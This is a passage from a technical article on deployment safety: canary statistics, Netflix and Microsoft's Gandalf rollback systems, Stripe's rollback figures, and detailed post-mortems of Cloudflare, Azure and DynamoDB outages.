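| 0.11% | about 1.3 million | 36 hours |

The first row is only approximate because the baseline would average fewer than one error. With a 1% canary, a service with a hundredth of that traffic would need more than two days to detect even the doubling. A short bake time would detect only severe faults in such a service, however good the statistical method.

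Kayenta's fresh baseline also increases the number of requests the canary needs. About 12,300 would be enough if Kayenta compared the canary's error rate with that of the thousands of servers already running, which is known almost exactly. A small baseline has random variation of its own, which raises the number by half.

Netflix later found a way to learn more from the same traffic. In an ordinary canary, a user whose request fails may try again, reach a server with the old version and succeed, which hides part of the problem. The method described in InfoQ's *Sticky Canaries* keeps each user on the same version for the whole test, usually 45 minutes to an hour, so retries fail too and the fault shows up more clearly. The method also does more harm to users who get a bad version.

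A better metric can also help. Netflix publishes new versions of its catalogue data too often for an ordinary canary to finish between them. sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026), a copy of a Netflix engineering post, describes a separate check for this data. Its main signal is how many times per second customers try to start a film or programme, because damaged catalogue data may cause no errors in the software that serves it. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Data canary orchestrator*, the check detects a fault in 2.5 to 4 minutes, stops immediately if it finds one, and takes less than 10 minutes in total. Playback starts measure whether customers get what they came for, as the average delivery charge would for the online shop, and this kind of measure is even more important for an AI model.

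### Twenty metrics and a false alarm

Checking more metrics covers more kinds of fault but gives chance more opportunities. If a sound release has a 5% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty fails is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A pipeline that rolled back on any single failed test would reject almost two-thirds of sound releases. One remedy is to allow each metric only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. But detecting the same doubling of errors with the same power then takes about 40,000 requests in each group, more than twice as many as before.

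Kayenta's score is another way to limit false alarms. With a 98% confidence interval, a healthy canary has at most about a 1% chance of a false flag in the harmful direction on each metric. At that 1% rate, the chance of at least one false flag across twenty independent metrics is 18%. But if all twenty have equal weight, a canary with one flag still scores 95 and passes, and the chance of two or more flags is only 1.7%.

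The same tolerance lets through a real fault that affects only one metric. If the online shop monitored twenty metrics, including the average delivery charge, a release with the island-voucher mistake could fail on that metric and still score 95, unless the team had marked it as critical.

Real metrics are correlated, so these percentages are only a guide. An overloaded server answers slowly and returns more errors, which makes two false flags at once more likely than calculated. Successive readings from one server also tend to be similar, so sixty readings in an hour contain less information than sixty separate experiments. A team can measure its own false-alarm rate by running the same version on the canary and the baseline and counting how often the canary fails.

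### Gandalf: finding the release that caused the fault

Kayenta compares a canary with a baseline that differs from it in one change, so if the canary performs worse, that change is the likely cause. The cause is harder to identify on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which has more than 300 rollouts every day. About 45% of its clusters (groups of servers) receive several on the same day, so when machines start to fail, the cause could be any of these releases or none of them. Amazon's pipelines respond by rolling back everything the team is deploying in the Region. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that instead tries to identify the release responsible and stop only that one.

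It first groups similar error messages into types of fault. It then forecasts each type's hourly count from the past 30 days of data and marks a count as abnormal if it is more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

Gandalf then examines timing. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component updated there beforehand. If a component's update came *after* the fault, the fault counts as a veto, which is evidence that the component was not to blame. For each component and type of fault, Gandalf combines the votes and vetoes in a score:

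S = Σ wᵢ × log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

*Pᵢ* is the number of votes within 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or the whole period since the update, and *B* is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before it. Only windows with more votes than vetoes count. The weights *wᵢ* are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If a fault appears on 40 machines within an hour of an update, all four windows include it and the weights add up to 15. If it appears on the same 40 machines two days later, only the two longest windows include it and the weights add up to 3, so its score is a fifth as high.

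Gandalf also drops a suspect unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault received that update during the period. It reduces the scores of older rollouts and selects the remaining component with the highest score. A classifier trained on past cases then decides whether enough machines, clusters and customers are affected to justify stopping the rollout. Gandalf can stop a rollout automatically, but the team that owns the component investigates and repairs the fault.

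Gandalf runs two versions of the analysis in parallel. The fast one examines the hour before and after each update and reaches a decision in about five minutes. The slower one covers 30 days of data and takes about three hours. In one case, machines began to crash between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their network software, because the update script had missed one type of hardware. Gandalf linked the crashes to the right update even though many others were in progress.

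At the time of the paper, Gandalf monitored 23 components and analysed more than 20 terabytes of data a day. The results from 2018 cover two kinds of rollout:

| | Software on the machines that run customers' systems | Services that manage those machines |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rollouts caught | 155 | 37 |
| Precision | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Recall, as published | 100% | 99.8% |

The 100% recall figure means that no bad rollout of this kind caused a high-impact outage, so it excludes smaller faults that Gandalf may have missed. For the management services, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real problems. It caught 37 of 39 bad rollouts, a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The published recall of 99.8% matches the share of approved deployments that were sound.

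Even 94.9% is a strong result, because only about 39 of the 1,200 deployments were bad. A system that caught the same 37 but raised a false alarm on 5% of the sound deployments would also have stopped 58 good ones, giving it a precision of 39%.

Much of Gandalf's performance depended on engineers' knowledge. Teams can mark a type of fault as usually a real bug or usually noise, and they had adjusted 47% of the fault types in this way. When Li and colleagues removed the adjustments for new types of fault in a later test, recall fell by 73.2%. Performance also depended on the input data. In one of the two missed problems, the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component reported only a general "timeout", which many harmless events also produce.

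People could overrule Gandalf, and in one case they did so wrongly. Gandalf stopped an update in the canary regions because another component had started to fail. The team behind the update was sure from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager let it continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, and the team investigated and found that the update had caused the failures.

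*Advancing safe deployment with AIOps*, a later account from Microsoft Azure, describes Gandalf as part of a wider set of automated tools for running the cloud.

### What a false rollback costs

A false rollback delays a sound change, which may be a security fix, and takes up the time of whoever has to investigate a fault that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues write that developers who waste time on false alarms stop trusting the system's later decisions. They found that small teams often preferred fewer false alarms, while teams with critical services wanted to catch every problem. For the urgent fix for the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws in 2018, Microsoft tuned Gandalf for very high recall because it had enough engineers available to check every alarm.

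Automatic rollbacks can be common. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%. The post does not give the year, and the figures are second-hand. Stripe's annual letter for 2023 (Stripe, 2024) describes the company's release process in detail, but the passage on reliability contains neither number.

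The total of 5,978 deployments a year does match the rate in Lenny's Podcast's *David Singleton on Stripe*, a summary of an interview with the company's chief technology officer, which gives 16.4 a day for the core payments interface. The figures therefore probably cover only that interface. Stripe's letter reports about 400 deployments a day to one of its core services, and a Stripe job advertisement, *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform*, mentions thousands a day across the company. The 18% may not apply to either of these larger totals.

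Nor do the figures show how many of the 1,100 rollbacks were necessary. Suppose that Stripe's checks catch 90% of bad releases. Two very different situations would then produce the same total:

| | If 5% of sound releases cause a false alarm | If 15% do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad releases | about 940 | about 270 |
| Correct rollbacks | about 850 | about 240 |
| False rollbacks | about 250 | about 860 |
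| Bad releases missed | about 90 | about 30 |

In the first case, Stripe has good health checks and many bad releases. In the second, it has far fewer bad releases, and nearly four in five rollbacks are mistakes. If an engineer spends an hour investigating each mistaken rollback, that adds up to 250 hours a year in the first case and 860 in the second.

Stripe has reason to accept many false alarms, because its customers lose a sale when a payment fails. Its letter describes a rollout that starts on one machine and then expands to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic, while the system checks 55,000 metrics. If the system detects an anomaly, it takes the machines running the new version out of service and sends their traffic to the old version. With that many metrics, independent tests at the 5% level would produce about 2,750 false alarms in every healthy rollout, so Stripe must use much stricter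 limits or combine the metrics in some way, though the letter does not explain which.

The letter also describes a bad change that got past these checks in February 2024. It reached 1% of Stripe's most critical traffic, and payments failed for six minutes. The three worst-affected businesses had 39, 15 and 12 failed payments. One incident is not enough to estimate how many bad releases the checks miss. To estimate the share of false rollbacks, Stripe would have to count how many of the 1,100 releases it later redeployed unchanged without trouble.

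## Cloudflare in 2025: configuration files that reached every server at once

A health check can stop a bad change early only if the change goes out in stages. Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors to block attacks and speed up delivery, already released its software this way. Each new version went first to employees, then to a growing share of customers, and the system automatically reversed the release if its measurements looked wrong. Configuration changes, which alter how running software behaves without replacing it, could take a separate route that reached every server within seconds. Changes sent by that route led to outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025.

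### 18 November: a list that grew too long

Cloudflare's Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to be automated. The outage came from a fault in the file that lists the model's "features" (the traits of a request that it considers), not from the model itself. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a program generated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers' changing tactics.

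To build the file, the program ran a database query that listed the columns of a certain table. The query specified the table but not the database that held it. This had always worked because the query had access to only one database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began rolling out a permissions change that also made the underlying tables in another database visible. The query then returned duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size.

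The proxy, the program on each server that handles visitors' requests, reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60. The bad file held more than 200, although Prince does not explain how a doubling raised the count that far. The proxy checked the limit, but its code could not handle a failed check, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025) reported that the outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services.

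Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and only the new one crashed. The old one kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked real visitors. A health check that counted only server errors would have missed the blocked visitors.

### Why the network kept recovering

Engineers were applying the permissions change to the database gradually. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the database and a good file otherwise. Each file went to every server, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Internal faults don't usually behave this way, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time, which strengthened their suspicion.

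Engineers rolled out the database change in stages, but any bad file it produced went to every server at once. If they had updated 10% of the database and the query ran on a random part each time, each file would have had a 10% chance of being bad. With twelve new files an hour, the chance of at least one bad file in an hour would have been 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. Comparing canary servers with a baseline would not have helped either, because every server had the same file.

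A fault that comes and goes can also make an automatic rollback look successful when it hasn't fixed the cause. If a pipeline had reversed an unrelated release just before a good file arrived, the network would have recovered anyway. The pipeline would have needed to monitor several five-minute cycles to detect that the fault remained.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers first saw errors. The engineers initially worked on Workers KV, a data store that many other Cloudflare products use, because its slow responses were the first symptom they saw. At 13:05 they made Workers KV bypass the failing proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped generating and distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent an old, tested file to all servers and restarted the proxy. If they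 had left the generator running, another bad file would have replaced the good one within minutes. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

### 5 December: a kill switch with a latent defect

The December outage began with an attempt to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers increased how much of each request the proxy could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the gradual rollout of this change, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

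Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure for using a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a misbehaving rule. The kill switch had worked several times before, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, but its code then failed when it tried to read results that the rule had not produced. This defect had gone unnoticed in the old proxy for many years.

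From 08:47, the fault affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. The reversal reached the whole network a minute later, through the same fast route that had spread the fault.

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) points out that features meant to improve reliability add complexity, which can create new ways to fail. Hochstein also warns against concluding from two outages in less than three weeks that Cloudflare was becoming less reliable, because random outages normally cluster. If twelve independent outages fell at random across a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be only about 1 in 18,600.

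In both outages, a configuration change spread to the entire network in seconds, reached code that could not handle an unexpected input, and stayed in place until people reversed it. These similarities are better evidence of a weakness than the outages' timing. The choice of proxy made less difference. The new proxy, written in the programming language Rust, avoided the December error because Rust's strict checks prevent that kind of mistake, but it crashed in November.

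### Which safeguards the changes bypassed

| Safeguard | Did Cloudflare have it? | Did these changes go through it? | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Yes, for software | The November file met its size limit only on live servers. In December, nobody had tested the kill switch on an "execute" rule. | Yes, if the checks had covered these cases |
| Staged rollout with bake time | Yes, for software | No | Yes, because both faults appeared within minutes |
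| Health checks | Yes | Only once the change was everywhere | Only in combination with staging |
| Automatic rollback | Yes, for software | No, engineers restored service by hand | Yes, but in November it would also have had to stop new files |
| Cooldown after a failure | Cloudflare froze network changes only after the December outage | No | A complete freeze after November would have prevented the December outage but also blocked the React protection |

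A staged rollout would have made the largest difference. In December, 28% of traffic failed for 25 minutes, equivalent to a complete outage of seven minutes. If the change had gone first to 1% of servers and the pipeline had reversed it after five minutes, the equivalent would have been less than one second. To catch the failure, the alerts would have had to measure that 1% separately, as Amazon's one-box alarms do.

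But staging does not catch everything. As paddo notes, Azure Front Door, a similar Microsoft service, had a staged rollout and still failed in October 2025.

### Checking a file that nobody wrote

A permissions change in another system lengthened the feature file and caused the November outage. Nobody had edited the file or the program that generated it, so no reviewer saw a proposal to lengthen it. The program produced a new file every five minutes, or 288 a day, far too many for people to inspect. Paddo argues that the fastest ways to change a live system are usually outside the code pipeline, where more people can make changes and fewer people check them.

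Generated data therefore needs automatic checks at least as strict as those for code. Prince promised that Cloudflare would treat its own generated files with the same suspicion as input from customers. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends checking the meaning of a configuration file as well as its format, and raising an alert if a new file is much smaller than the last. A similar check for growth would have caught the feature file. Before publishing such a file, a pipeline could:

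- reject it if any feature appears twice
- reject it if it has more features than the proxy can hold
- hold it back if the number of features has changed by more than, say, 20%
- load it into a test copy of the real proxy and send some requests

The limit on growth would also hold back legitimate changes. If engineers deliberately added 20 features to the existing 60, they would have to raise the limit for that release.

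Loading the file into the real program matters because a separate validator may be based on a wrong assumption about the program. This happened in July 2024 at CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs partly inside the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The software regularly receives data files with rules for recognising new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule was defined with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Early rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value and the tests passed. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The validator approved the file because it checked it against the 21-field definition. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a 21st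 value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the data files. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released this file because it trusted the validator, an earlier stress test and the success of previous rules of the same type. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values, added tests for every new rule and introduced staged releases for the data files.

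### Keeping the old file

When a new file is invalid, the program should usually keep using the old one and alert somebody, as Google recommends. When the first bad file arrived in November, each server already had a good one that was only minutes old. Keeping that file would have left bot detection slightly out of date, whereas the crash disrupted traffic for about three hours.

*Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan Cloudflare published on 19 December, calls for the proxy to let requests through with a reasonable default score even if the entire bot-detection module fails. Engineers call this "failing open", while a system that "fails closed" refuses requests. The better choice depends on the service. Cloudflare Access, which checks who may enter a company's private applications, failed closed in November, so many employees could not log in, but nobody got in without the check.

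Old data can also cause harm, for example if an outdated list of permissions still gives a dismissed employee access. Google therefore advises teams to raise an alert well before data expires. A newly started server may have no earlier file in memory, so it needs a stored copy.

This safeguard works only if the program detects the problem. In November, the old proxy kept running but gave every request the same wrong score. In December, the change was a legitimate instruction to turn off a rule, so there was no invalid file to reject. CrowdStrike's file had passed its validator. A staged release limits the damage in such cases because it relies on the effects of a change, even when the change looks valid.

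### The case for instant changes

Security companies have a good reason to build fast ways to deliver changes. Somebody often publishes a working attack soon after researchers disclose a flaw, and Cloudflare's firewall can protect websites whose owners have not yet repaired their software. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) gives the example of a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Soon after the flaw was disclosed in May 2019, Cloudflare saw a huge rise in attempts to exploit it. At that time, the company's configuration system typically delivered a change to every machine worldwide within 2.3 seconds.

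In July 2019, a faulty firewall rule spread just as quickly and disabled much of Cloudflare's service for 27 minutes. The rule used up the servers' processing capacity, and Cloudflare's tests did not measure processor use. It was a routine improvement in trial mode and could not yet block attacks, so releasing it instantly did not benefit customers. Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages and keep instant release for active attacks. But the promise covered only firewall rules, and in 2025 changes to the feature file and the kill switch could still reach every server at once.

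Whether staging a change is worthwhile depends on how urgent the change is. Cloudflare's firewall team handled 476 requests to change rules in the 60 days before the 2019 outage, or about 2,900 a year. If staging delayed each change by five minutes and prevented one 27-minute global outage a year, the company would accept about 14,500 minutes of delayed protection to avoid 27 minutes of outage. Staging would then be worthwhile if a minute's delay did, on average, less than roughly 1/540 as much harm as a minute of global outage. That is very probably true for a routine rule, but it may not be for a rule against an attack already in progress on thousands of websites, or for an urgent security patch.

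Neither of the 2025 changes was that urgent. Turning off the internal testing tool could have waited for days. The feature file needed frequent updates, but a short canary stage would have delayed each one by only a few minutes. Cloudflare concluded in December 2025 that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

A company can still release changes quickly in an emergency without maintaining a separate, less careful system. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, recommends building one release system that can work as fast as anyone might ever need, then limiting its speed by policy. In an emergency, engineers loosen the limits on a system they already know works from daily use. Faster releases leave less time for testing, however, and a hurried repair may cause another outage. Permission to loosen the limits is also a form of control-plane authority.

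Fast routes are most valuable for undoing a change. In December, the reversal reached every server in about a minute. But Joyner and colleagues warn that returning to an older version can reopen a security hole.

### Code Orange: Fail Small

Cloudflare gave its repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", priority over all other work. It promised three changes by the end of March 2026. All production systems would release configuration changes in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. Programs would behave predictably when something they depended on failed. Engineers would have access to the tools they needed in an emergency. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had blocked staff from using some of those tools. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a service that had failed.

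The programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customites use their own blocks of internet addresses with Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. Staff had been removing unwanted blocks by hand, which was risky, so engineers wrote a task to automate the work. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion but left the filter's value empty. The server therefore returned every block, and the task began to delete them all. By the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of its customers' 4,306 blocks.

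Hochstein (2026) observes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that the engineers were trying to make a dangerous manual operation safer when a bug in the automation caused the outage. Their tests followed the steps a customer would take but did not cover the task acting on its own. The task deleted blocks gradually, so about three-quarters of them remained. Recovery was slow because the task had also deleted the settings that connected some blocks to Cloudflare's services. Engineers restored the last of about 300 such blocks at 23:03, five hours after the deletions began.

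Tuber and Trumic promised an automatic stop for deletions that are too fast or too broad. The task removed about 22 blocks a minute, so a cap of 20 an hour, for example, would have limited the loss to 20 blocks in the 50 minutes before the engineer intervened.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, declared the programme complete. The programme's main product is Snapstone, a system that packages configuration changes, releases them in stages and rolls them back automatically if health checks fail. Cloudflare says Snapstone can handle both data files like the one in November and control settings like the one in December. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps the old one where possible. Otherwise it fails open or closed, depending on the product. The company also created backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed its emergency procedures with more than 200 staff.

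Cloudflare has turned the lessons into written rules for engineers, and AI reviewers check code against them. If a reviewer finds a possible violation, a person must look at the change. The company says that if it had enforced these rules earlier, the code changes behind both 2025 outages would have been rejected. That is plausible for the November crash, because one rule bans the command that caused it, and even a simple text search can find that command. Another rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. Violations of this rule are much harder to recognise, and the AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested approved many wrong patches.

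The new staging applies to Cloudflare's internal configuration changes "in most cases". Cloudflare gives no figures for how many still go out instantly, how many bad changes Snapstone has stopped or how often it has rolled back a good one.

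## Azure and DynamoDB: faults that defeated several safeguards together

Cloudflare's 2025 outages spread worldwide because configuration changes could skip the company's safeguards. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which does similar work, already released configuration changes in stages, with a health check at every stage and a last known good copy to return to. It still failed worldwide on 29 October 2025 because one fault got past all of these safeguards. Microsoft and Amazon have described three other such common-cause failures, from 2020, 2025 and 2026. Neither company attributes any of the four to AI.

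### Azure Active Directory: one defect, two lost safeguards

Azure Active Directory (Azure AD) confirms the identity of people who sign in to Microsoft's services and to many other companies' applications. Microsoft normally released each new version to five groups of servers, or "rings", over several days. The first ring held no customer data and the next served only Microsoft's own users, according to the company's account in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*.

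On 28 September 2020, Microsoft released an update that made the servers crash as they started. A test ring would easily have caught the fault, but a latent defect made the release system misread the data specifying where the update should go and send it to every ring at once. Automatic rollback began within minutes but failed because it needed the same data, which the defect had corrupted. Engineers had to reverse the update by hand. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020) reports that sign-ins failed for about three hours and that full recovery took another two.

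CRN's *Six Things To Know About the Latest Microsoft Cloud Outage* quotes Microsoft's preliminary analysis, which listed "three separate and unrelated issues": a bug in the update, an error in the tool that limits where a release goes, and a bug in the rollback mechanism. Microsoft's later analysis traced the last two to a single defect, which makes all three more likely to occur together. If each problem affected one release in 100 and all three were independent, they would coincide in one release in a million, but if one defect causes two of them, the figure is one in 10,000.

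Microsoft was already introducing a backup sign-in system at the time of this outage, but the backup did not help when Azure AD failed again in March 2021. It could issue tokens, which let a signed-in person use an application. But applications also have to confirm that a token is genuine, and Microsoft's *Notification* explains that this step still depended on the part of Azure AD that had failed.

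### Azure Front Door: a crash after the health checks

Azure Front Door receives visitors' requests at more than 210 sites around the world and passes them to customers' websites and applications. Customers can change their own settings, such as firewall rules, at any time. A central control system translates the settings into data for the servers, and a release system called ConfigShield distributes the data. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe how ConfigShield worked before the outage. It sent each change to a small group of servers, then to a canary, then to the rest in growing waves. Errors and response times had to stay within strict limits at each stage, and each health check also rechecked the previous stage. The whole rollout took 5 to 10 minutes, which is normal for such services. The system then updated the last known good copy.

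ConfigShield had blocked an earlier fault on 7 October, when a defect in the control system produced data that the servers could not handle. Two days later, engineers bypassed the protection while clearing out the stuck data by hand. The data reached more servers and some of them crashed, which reduced availability mainly in Europe (by about 6%) and Africa (about 16%).

On 29 October nobody bypassed anything. Two versions of the control system had processed a sequence of valid customer changes, and together they produced data that was incompatible with the servers' software. Each server handled new data in four steps:

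1. The master process, which controls the other programs on the server, loaded the data.
2. The worker processes, which serve visitors, used it for new requests and finished current requests with the old data.
3. The server reported success to the release system.
4. The master process later freed the memory that the old data had occupied.

The server crashed in step 4, after it had reported success. A program counts how many of its parts are still using a piece of memory so that it can free the memory once none are, and this counting had a latent bug. The health checks correctly found that the servers were working, but the servers failed soon afterwards.

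The same delay applied at every stage, so more stages of the same length would not have helped much. Suppose a rollout has five stages of two minutes each, and a fault crashes each server 12 minutes after that server loads new data. The canary loads the data at minute 0 and passes its checks. The last servers load it at minute 8 and pass their checks at minute 10. The canary crashes at minute 12, when every server already has the data. A second monitoring program, or an AI agent reading the same measurements, would have approved the rollout too.

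The delay also defeated the rollback. ConfigShield had updated the last known good copy as soon as the rollout finished, so by the time the servers crashed, the copy contained the bad data.

A separate defect made the recovery much longer. A crash of the master process disabled the whole server. Each server kept a local store of translated settings so that it could restart in about an hour, but *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recovery program wrongly discarded this store. The servers had to translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, which took about four and a half hours. The disruption lasted from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC, nearly eight and a half hours, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from one affected customer.

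Microsoft's first explanation, quoted by The Stack, was "an inadvertent tenant configuration change", where a tenant is a customer. That suggests a single wrong setting, which a stricter format check might have rejected. The later account describes a combination of changes and software versions, which is much harder to recognise in advance. Amazon's engineers look for problems of this kind with upgrade-downgrade tests, which run old and new versions side by side.

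### Moving the fault to where a check can find it

Microsoft blocked all customer configuration changes from 29 October to 5 November while it installed the most urgent repairs. The most important repair reordered the four steps so that a server now finishes all processing, including the clean-up, before it reports success. Tiwari and colleagues say that bad data now shows up within 10 seconds at every stage. In the example above, the fault would appear on the first servers and the rollout would stop there.

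Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the bake time, which raised the time for a full rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45. By March 2026 it had fallen to about 20. According to Microsoft's help page for the service, a second change has to wait for the first to finish, so two in a row can take about 40 minutes. A customer who enters a wrong setting and corrects it at once may therefore wait that long for the correction to take effect. Before the outage, two full rollouts would have taken 20 minutes at most.

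Another new safeguard, called Food Taster, is a separate process on every server that loads new data before the master and worker processes do. If it crashes, they never receive the data. Microsoft tested it in January 2026 with deliberately faulty settings. Food Taster crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customer traffic was unaffected. But Food Taster does not serve visitors, so it could miss a fault that occurs only when a server handles real requests. Microsoft covers part of that gap by letting the workers continue with their existing settings if the master process crashes.

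The contaminated last known good copy needs a different remedy. A copy protects against a fault only if the fault would have appeared before the system saved the copy. A copy that is always 24 hours old can't contain a change that causes a crash after 12 minutes or 12 hours, but it can contain one that causes a crash after two days. Microsoft now runs some of its own critical services on a separate group of servers with day-old configuration, and its engineers can return to any earlier saved copy with one click.

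An old copy also lacks every good change made since. If 1% of 300,000 customers changed a setting each day, returning to a day-old copy would undo the latest changes of about 3,000 customers, including new firewall rules and security certificates. It is therefore safer to keep several copies of different ages, try the most recent first and go further back only if the fault remains. An unattended system would need to do this by itself, waiting long enough after each attempt to detect whether the fault has gone.

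### DynamoDB: acting on a check that had gone out of date

Ten days before the Front Door outage, Amazon's database service DynamoDB failed in AWS's Northern Virginia Region because of a fault in the system that maintains its DNS records. DNS translates a service's name into the numeric addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these records in each Region, and they change constantly as machines join, fail or fill up, so Amazon updates them automatically.

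AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the work is divided between two programs. The Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines behind each address and the share of traffic for each. The Enactor puts the plan into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in three Availability Zones, so that the loss of one zone doesn't stop the updates. On the night of 19 October, two of them, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

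1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. It began to update the addresses one by one, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. Enactor B took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every address.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check from step 1.
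4. Enactor B began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the plan that A had just put into use.

The deletion left DynamoDB's main address pointing to no machines. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, no program could open a new connection through it, and neither could the many AWS services that store their own data in DynamoDB.

The version check and the clean-up each worked as intended when nothing was late. The clean-up was safe only while no old plan was in use, which the version check was supposed to guarantee, so both protections failed once the check was out of date. Another safeguard, which applied each update completely or not at all, did not help because it did not test whether the plan was the newest.

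The Enactors could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked all later updates from every Enactor. Running three copies protects against the loss of a machine or a zone, but not against this fault, because all three ran the same program on the same stored plans. Engineers found the cause at 12:38 a.m. They had to repair some of their internal tools before restoring the records at 2:25 a.m.

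Ordinary tests rarely find a fault that depends on such exact timing. Suppose the Planner writes one plan a minute in each of 30 Regions, and one plan in ten million triggers the fault. At about 15.8 million plans a year, the fault would occur once or twice a year, but a test with 100,000 plans would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. More frequent automatic changes make such faults occur more often, even if each change is as safe as before.

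The standard remedy is to combine the check and the write in a single step. The system that stores the records would accept a plan only if its number was higher than the stored plan's. The clean-up would also need a rule against deleting a plan in use. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the fault and add protection against wrong plans before turning them on again. AI agents that operate live systems can make the same mistake, because they may read a system's state, spend several minutes working out what to do, and then act on outdated information.

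### How health checks removed working servers

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m., but some AWS services had trouble for another 12 hours, partly because of automatic reactions to the first failure. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, has a management system that must contact each physical server every few minutes. That contact depended on DynamoDB, so servers gradually became unregistered during the outage, and EC2 does not start new virtual machines on unregistered servers.

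When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to re-register so many servers that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had registered every server. New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog of network settings left some of them unreachable for hours.

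The backlog caused false failures in the health checks of Amazon's Network Load Balancer, which spreads requests across servers. The health-check system brought new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed although the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The automatic system removed them from service, then returned them when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which caused the load balancers to withdraw whole zones from use. Applications that needed those servers began to return errors.

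Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic withdrawal of zones, a safeguard that had become the cause of the failure. All the healthy servers came back, and the connection errors stopped. Microsoft had similar trouble in September 2026.

Automatic repair also did harm in Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, which tried to replace some machines whose credentials had expired. EC2 could not supply new machines, so the replacements stalled and customers could not use the affected databases. AWS operators restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

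### Speed limits on automatic reactions

After the outage, AWS announced a "velocity control" for its load balancers, which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose a service has 90 servers, 30 in each of three zones, and needs 60 to handle all its requests. A faulty health check wrongly marks every server in two zones as unhealthy. Without a limit, the load balancer removes 60 working servers, and the remaining 30 can answer at most half of the requests. With a limit of 30 removals, 60 servers remain and no requests fail.

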